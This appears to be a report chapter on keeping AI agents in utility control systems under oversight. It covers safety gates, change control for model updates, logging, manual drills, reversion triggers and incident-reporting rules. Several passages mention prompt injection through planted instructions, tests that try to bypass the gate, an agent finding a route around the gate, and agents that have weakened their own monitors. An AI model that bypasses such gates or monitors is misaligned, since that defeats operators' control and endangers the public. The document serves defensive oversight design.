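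The best argument for keeping learned models out of safety functions is that assessors can then judge protection without understanding the agent. The flow switch at the water works would protect just as well if the vendor replaced the agent's model. The main drawback is losing warnings that only a learned model might give, such as of an unusual vibration before a pump breaks. Engineers can keep much of the benefit by letting a learned model trigger protection but never prevent it. Needless shutdowns carry risks, but if the model misses something, the conventional protection is still in place.

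A different view is that no agent should act directly without a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI comes close, since it would require developers of high-risk systems to provide a quantitative guarantee. Dai and colleagues likewise want hard limits to hold throughout an operation, because a system that is almost always safe is not good enough where failures are catastrophic. This view is strongest when the adversary is persistent, because someone who keeps trying can eventually succeed against almost any measured failure rate.

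A strict proof requirement would also block actions whose possible harm is small but hard to quantify, and it could encourage developers to prove whatever is easy to prove. The solar utility had a valid proof but would still have approved a release that exceeded the limit when the sun came out. The requirement need not be burdensome, though, as the dosing pump example shows.

The power industry is moving towards a risk-based approach that accepts layered safeguards and measured rates. In August 2026, EPRI (2026), the industry's research institute, announced a project to define levels of autonomy and tiers of use, with evidence templates for both the AI system's provider and the utility that deploys it. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC, two large grid operators and many utilities among the founding members, along with Microsoft and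 NVIDIA, which profit when utilities adopt AI. The announcement sets no thresholds. Bensalem and colleagues defend a more formal version, with separate layers for the user's intentions, the state of the surroundings and the physical movement, each with a measured probability of success. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, the whole system succeeds at least 97% of the time. They concede that nobody yet has a good way to estimate these probabilities from an agent's runs, because the runs are not independent.

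The risk-based approach can weigh the harm of refusing an agent as well as the harm of allowing it. For example, operators who have to approve 18,000 proposals a year get tired and make mistakes too. The approach's main weakness is that it depends on judgment, often by people who want the project to go ahead. It also handles attackers poorly, because no measured rate stays valid once an attacker adapts to it.

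The grades draw on all these views. They keep learned models away from protection systems, require a proof where a direct command could cause serious harm, and rely on measured rates for advice and for minor harms. Someone who rejects the grades will probably disagree about where serious harm begins. For example, most utilities would tolerate a voltage of 105.8% for a few minutes, but a hospital on the feeder might not.

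Vendors tend to overstate the cost of refusing an agent by comparing the agent with doing nothing. CISA and its partners advise operators to first consider whether an established technology would meet the need. If a conventional program could recover 450 of the 600 MWh on the solar feeder, refusing the agent would lose the other 150 MWh a year, worth $6,000. Refusing an agent that restores power after storms could cost far more, and an assessor should ask for that figure too.

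Small utilities would struggle with any of these approaches. A town of 4,000 people can't commission a proof or an eight-week red-team test, and if the rules require them, it will either go without the agent or connect one quietly. Sharing the evidence would help. If the proof and independent tests of a dosing gate cost $300,000, a hundred works could pay $3,000 each, and each would then check only its own pump, flow, water and wiring. EPRI's split between the provider's evidence and the utility's would suit this arrangement. However, a flaw in the shared design would affect all hundred works at once, so each should also keep a local physical limit, such as the flow switch, behind the gate.

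## Keeping an approval valid after deployment

Suppose the water works meets the assessor's conditions, and the agent starts setting the caustic soda dose in March. In May the vendor replaces the agent's model with a newer one. In July a contractor fits a larger dosing pump. Each change makes part of the safety case false, but staff may not notice, because the file still holds the same test reports and proof. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating agents, and only 14 deal with whether evidence stays valid over time.

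### Which changes void which evidence

A measured rate describes the agent, the filter and the people who took part in the test, while a proof describes the gate and the equipment behind it. A proof that holds whatever the agent proposes stays valid when the model is replaced, but a change to the equipment, such as a new pump, can invalidate it.

| Change | Measured rates | Proof | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
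| New model version or prompt | Void | Stands if it allows for any command from the agent | Repeat the error tests and the red-team test |
| New tool or wider permissions | Void | Stands only if the gate checks the new commands too | List what the account can now send; try to bypass the gate |
| Retrained filter or new threshold | Void for the filter | Stands | Measure detection and false alarms on fresh cases; attack the new version |
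| New source of documents | Void for attacks; doubtful for mistakes | Stands if the gate doesn't use the documents | Plant instructions in the new source |
| New pump, line rating or network layout | May stand for tasks such as reading work orders | Void until an engineer recalculates it | Update the gate's model and compare it with the equipment |
| New or relocated sensor | Mostly stand | Void if the sensor's error or wiring has changed | Calibrate it; falsify its reading in a test |
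| New gate software | Stand for the agent | Void for the installed program | Verify the new code and repeat the bypass test |
| New approval screen or shift pattern | Void for human approval | Stands | Slip known unsafe proposals into the queue |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Void for attacks | Stands unless the attack breaks an assumption | Give the method to the red team |

Redoing a proof can be quick. If the utility replaces the tank's pump with one that delivers 180 m³ an hour, five minutes of pumping raises the level by 0.15 m instead of 0.10 m, so the gate's threshold has to drop from 4.85 m to 4.80 m. It is harder to make sure that the crew who fit the pump tell the engineer who maintains the gate.

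Re-measuring a low rate of unsafe proposals takes a long time. The dosing agent made about one unsafe proposal in 9,000. By the rule of three, showing that a new model is no worse takes about 27,000 proposals without an unsafe one, or 18 months of normal work. The vendor may release several models in that time. Testing in a simulator can produce that many proposals in days, but the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches real operation.

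The May update therefore affects only one of the utility's two claims. The flow switch and the pump's mechanical limit still stop an attacker, whichever model the agent runs on. But the utility assumed two unsafe commands a year when it claimed one accident in 100,000 years. If the new model issues ten, the figure becomes one in 20,000 years. A utility that expects frequent updates should leave enough margin for its claim to hold even if a new model issues more unsafe commands.

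Some changes that affect the approval happen outside the project. On the solar feeder, a homeowner might connect a 21st installation. The utility's connections department would approve it as routine, but it would add to the voltage rise in full sun, which the gate has to allow for. The connection form should therefore go to whoever maintains the gate's model.

### Change rules from nuclear power and medicine

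American nuclear plants have long had a rule for deciding which changes need permission. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a reactor's operator may change the plant or its procedures without a licence amendment unless the change affects the licence's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. As set out in eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator needs an amendment if the change would:

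- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, in the likelihood of a malfunction important to safety, or in the consequences of either (four separate criteria);
- make possible a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation in the plant's safety analysis.

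The operator has to write down why a change meets none of the criteria, and send the regulator a summary of its changes at least every 24 months. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years.

The water works could use similar criteria. A new dosing pump limited to 2.4 grams per second would give at most 34 milligrams per litre at the flow switch's limit of 70 litres per second. This is below the tested limit of 40 milligrams per litre, so the utility could fit the pump and file a written evaluation. A pump that delivers 3 grams per second could reach 43 milligrams per litre, so the utility would need approval before fitting it. A tool that lets the agent open a new valve also needs approval, because it makes a different accident possible.

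The last of the eight criteria is especially useful for proofs. An operator may not switch to another method of analysis unless the regulator has approved that method for the intended use. The operator may change part of the existing method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more conservative. Applied to a gate, the same rule would stop a developer from replacing the process model with a more permissive one in a routine update.

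The rule is harder to apply to a language model. An engineer can calculate what a bigger pump does, but someone has to test a new model to find out whether it will cause "more than a minimal increase" in unsafe commands, because the vendor's release notes don't show this.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to approve such tests in advance. A maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, listing the specific modifications it intends, the protocol for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those modifications without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. Mirto and colleagues note that the guidance on these plans is final, while the FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices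 over their lifetime is still a draft.

A plan for the dosing agent might permit a newer model from the same vendor with the same tools and permissions. Its protocol could require 27,000 simulated proposals with no more than an agreed number of unsafe ones, a fresh red-team test, and a month in which the new model only advises. If the new model fails any part, the old one stays in use. The plan couldn't cover "general improvements", because nobody can write a test for an unspecified change.

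### When the vendor controls the model

Both regimes assume that the organisation making the change knows about it beforehand. A utility that uses a model through a vendor's cloud may not know, because the vendor can alter the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without notice and without changing the model name the utility sees. The nuclear requirement for a written evaluation before each change can apply here only if the vendor agrees to hold each change until the evaluation is finished.

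The contract has to provide that delay. It should name a fixed version, require notice of any change, and keep the old version available until the utility has finished testing the new one. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop also called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. CISA and its partners want vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. They also suggest asking whether the product can run on the operator's premises, or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

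Keeping the agent on a fixed model version can delay security fixes. If the vendor discovers an attack that works on the old model, the plant remains exposed while the new one is tested. The plan should let the utility install an urgent fix immediately and limit the agent to giving advice until the tests are complete.

If the vendor refuses these terms, the assessor should assume that the model could change every day. The agent's measured rates are then no longer valid, so the utility can give the agent only the authority that a proof or a physical limit supports without them.

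### Records, refusals and drills

An approval should also require the operator to watch for unannounced changes. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), at NIST, describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as nascent, so the assessor will have to specify what to record rather than refer to a standard.

The equipment and the gate should write their own logs and send them through a one-way link to a server where the agent has no account. The file can also include the agent's explanation of what it did, as a claim to check. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, makes the same distinction and points out that agents have weakened their own monitors.

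Each log entry needs the model's version, the material the agent read, its proposal, the gate's decision and the readings afterwards. Investigators can't rely on rerunning the agent, because the same inputs may produce a different command. Companies typically delete such logs after 90 days, which may be too soon. TechRadar reports that in three of the 2026 incidents, between 72 days and about four months passed before the laboratory detected, reported or confirmed what its agent had done. At 18,000 dosing commands a year, the water works could easily keep its logs for the life of the approval.

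The operator should count every command the gate refuses and every near miss, such as an unsafe proposal that got past the filter before the flow switch stopped it. It should count unsafe commands separately from false rejections. A drop in refusals may mean that commands have started bypassing the gate. The operator can check for this by comparing the equipment's log with the gate's, because each command the equipment carries out should match one the gate released.

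Staff also need to practice running the plant without the agent. Each operator could dose by hand for one shift each quarter, with the agent's screens switched off and no advance warning. The drill should measure how long the operator takes to gain control, for comparison with the time available. If the holding tank gives 40 minutes before water reaches customers, an operator who needs 35 has only five minutes to spare. Five operators would complete 20 drills a year. Even if all 20 succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, so the results can support only modest credit for human intervention.

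### When to revert to conventional control

At the water works, the thresholds that CISA and its partners leave operators to set might look like this:

| Trigger | Agent's authority afterwards |
|---|---|
| The model's version differs from the approved one | Advice only, until the re-tests are complete |
| The agent makes three unsafe dosing proposals in a quarter | Advice only, until staff find the cause |
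| The flow switch trips while the flow meter reads above 75 litres per second | No dosing commands, until technicians find which one is wrong |
| The gate or the equipment stops logging | No commands at all |
| An operator fails a manual drill | Advice only on that operator's shifts, until retraining |

The second threshold shows how to choose a number. If the agent still averages two unsafe proposals a year, and they occur independently, the chance of three or more in a quarter is about 1.4%, so the agent would needlessly lose its authority about once in 17 years. If a new model averages ten a year, the chance rises to 46% per quarter, and staff would typically find out within about six months. That is too slow to replace testing before an update, but the threshold may catch a change that the vendor didn't mention.

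A broken assumption calls for a faster response than poor average performance. When the flow switch and the flow meter disagree, the operator no longer knows whether the dose limit holds and has no reason to wait for a second disagreement.

Reverting from the agent to conventional control has to be safe too. At the water works, a conventional controller can hold the dose at 20 milligrams per litre without a connection to the vendor. It should take over before the agent's access ends, and the agent should regain authority only when a person restores it. CISA and its partners ask operators to include the AI's failures, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, in the plant's existing safety and incident procedures. The operator can then test the changeover along with the plant's other emergency drills.

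### What a year of operation adds

Operating experience can improve the estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes. During 18 months of supervised use, the dosing agent made three unsafe proposals, or two a year. Suppose it makes five in its first year of acting directly. The simplest update pools the two periods:

estimated rate = (earlier events + new events) ÷ (earlier years + new years) = (3 + 5) ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 3.2 a year.

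Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the assessor describes the earlier evidence with a gamma distribution, the usual choice for such rates. If the other layers' failure probabilities are unchanged, an accident would now happen about once in 62,500 years, more often than the target of once in 100,000 years. The utility could meet the target again by letting the agent change the dose half as often, provided that this also halves the rate of its unsafe commands.

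If the first year had passed without an unsafe proposal, the estimate would have fallen to 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2 a year. If the vendor had changed the model at the start of that year, the earlier record would describe a different agent. An assessor might therefore give that record half its weight, counting it as 1.5 events in 0.75 years. Adding the year with five unsafe proposals would then give an estimate of 6.5 ÷ 1.75 = 3.7 a year.

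This calculation doesn't work for a patient attacker, who decides when to act. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder is already in the network, and that such an intruder would stay unnoticed for a year with 95% probability. If a plant without an intruder always has a quiet year, the chance of an intruder after one is

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) = 9.5%.

A year without a reported problem has lowered the assessor's suspicion by only half a percentage point. The 95% figure seems plausible, given that the second Triton victim had intruders in its networks for almost a year. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes tests of two infrastructure organisations. At one, CISA's testers broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved on to other systems, and the security team never flagged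 them. At the other, the security team caught the first attempt.

Finding no intruder is therefore more informative at a plant that has shown it can detect them. If monitoring would expose 90% of intruders within a year, a year with no detections reduces the 10% chance of an intruder to about 1%. The utility can look for evidence of such a detection rate by hiring testers to break in unannounced, although a real attacker may be more patient than testers on an eight-week contract.

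### What operators must report in late 2026

If something goes wrong, the law may require the operator to tell the government. The general US requirement is not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

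The 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations and require them to keep incident records for two years (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). It exempts many small businesses, but Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that the exemption does not apply to those that meet their sector's criteria. The final rule may differ on these points.

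Until then, most infrastructure operators report to CISA voluntarily, but reporting is mandatory in some sectors. Under NERC's standard CIP-008, grid operators must report a cyber incident within one hour of determining that it is reportable, and certain attempts by the end of the next day. Operators of critical pipelines must report within 24 hours under the Transportation Security Administration's directives.

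In the European Union, NIS2 requires operators to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to others. National laws that implement the directive set the details, including where to send reports.

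An agent's unsafe command doesn't always fit these definitions. National Law Review's account of CIRCIA describes an incident as one that jeopardises a system or its information "without lawful authority". An agent that makes a mistake while using valid credentials arguably has that authority. NIS2 has no such condition, so a mistake that interrupts the water supply may well count as an incident.

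### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (CISA, NIST and NSA) set out ten voluntary practices for incidents that an agent itself causes, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

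The practices define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on an agent's task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised use of physical actuators as one example. However, the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed it. The definition probably also excludes a permitted but dangerous command that an agent sends after misreading a work order. The table applies these definitions to the water works.

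| Event | CIRCIA, as proposed | NIS2 | October practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an honest work order and cuts off the town's water | Probably not | Probably, if the disruption is severe | Probably not |
| A planted instruction makes the agent do the same | Probably, if the harm is substantial | Yes, if the disruption is severe | No |
| The agent finds a route around the gate and starts a pump | Unclear; depends on its authority and the harm | Only if the effects are, or could be, severe | Yes |
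| The gate refuses an unsafe command | No | Voluntary | A near miss, if the agent was exceeding its task |

Several of the practices would work well in a plant. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents will find misconfigurations, and to place decoys, or "canaries", where an agent would touch them if it left its permitted area. A utility could put a dummy controller on the control network and raise an alarm whenever anything sends it a command. After an incident, organisations should keep the logs of rejected actions, rebuild from verified copies and replay the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

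Other practices need changes. For example, the agencies call for automatic shutdown of a misbehaving agent, but at the water works the shutdown has to wait until the conventional controller has taken over. According to the TechRadar article, the practices also call for monitoring the model, the software around it, the host and the network, but leave out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The laboratory can revoke only the credentials it controls, so an operator has to find and revoke the rest, including any the agent created.

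Operators may get better guidance later. NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Meanwhile, the assessor can set a condition of approval, such as requiring the water works to report within 24 hours any unsafe command that gets past a protection layer, whether the cause was a mistake, a planted instruction or an agent that exceeded its task.
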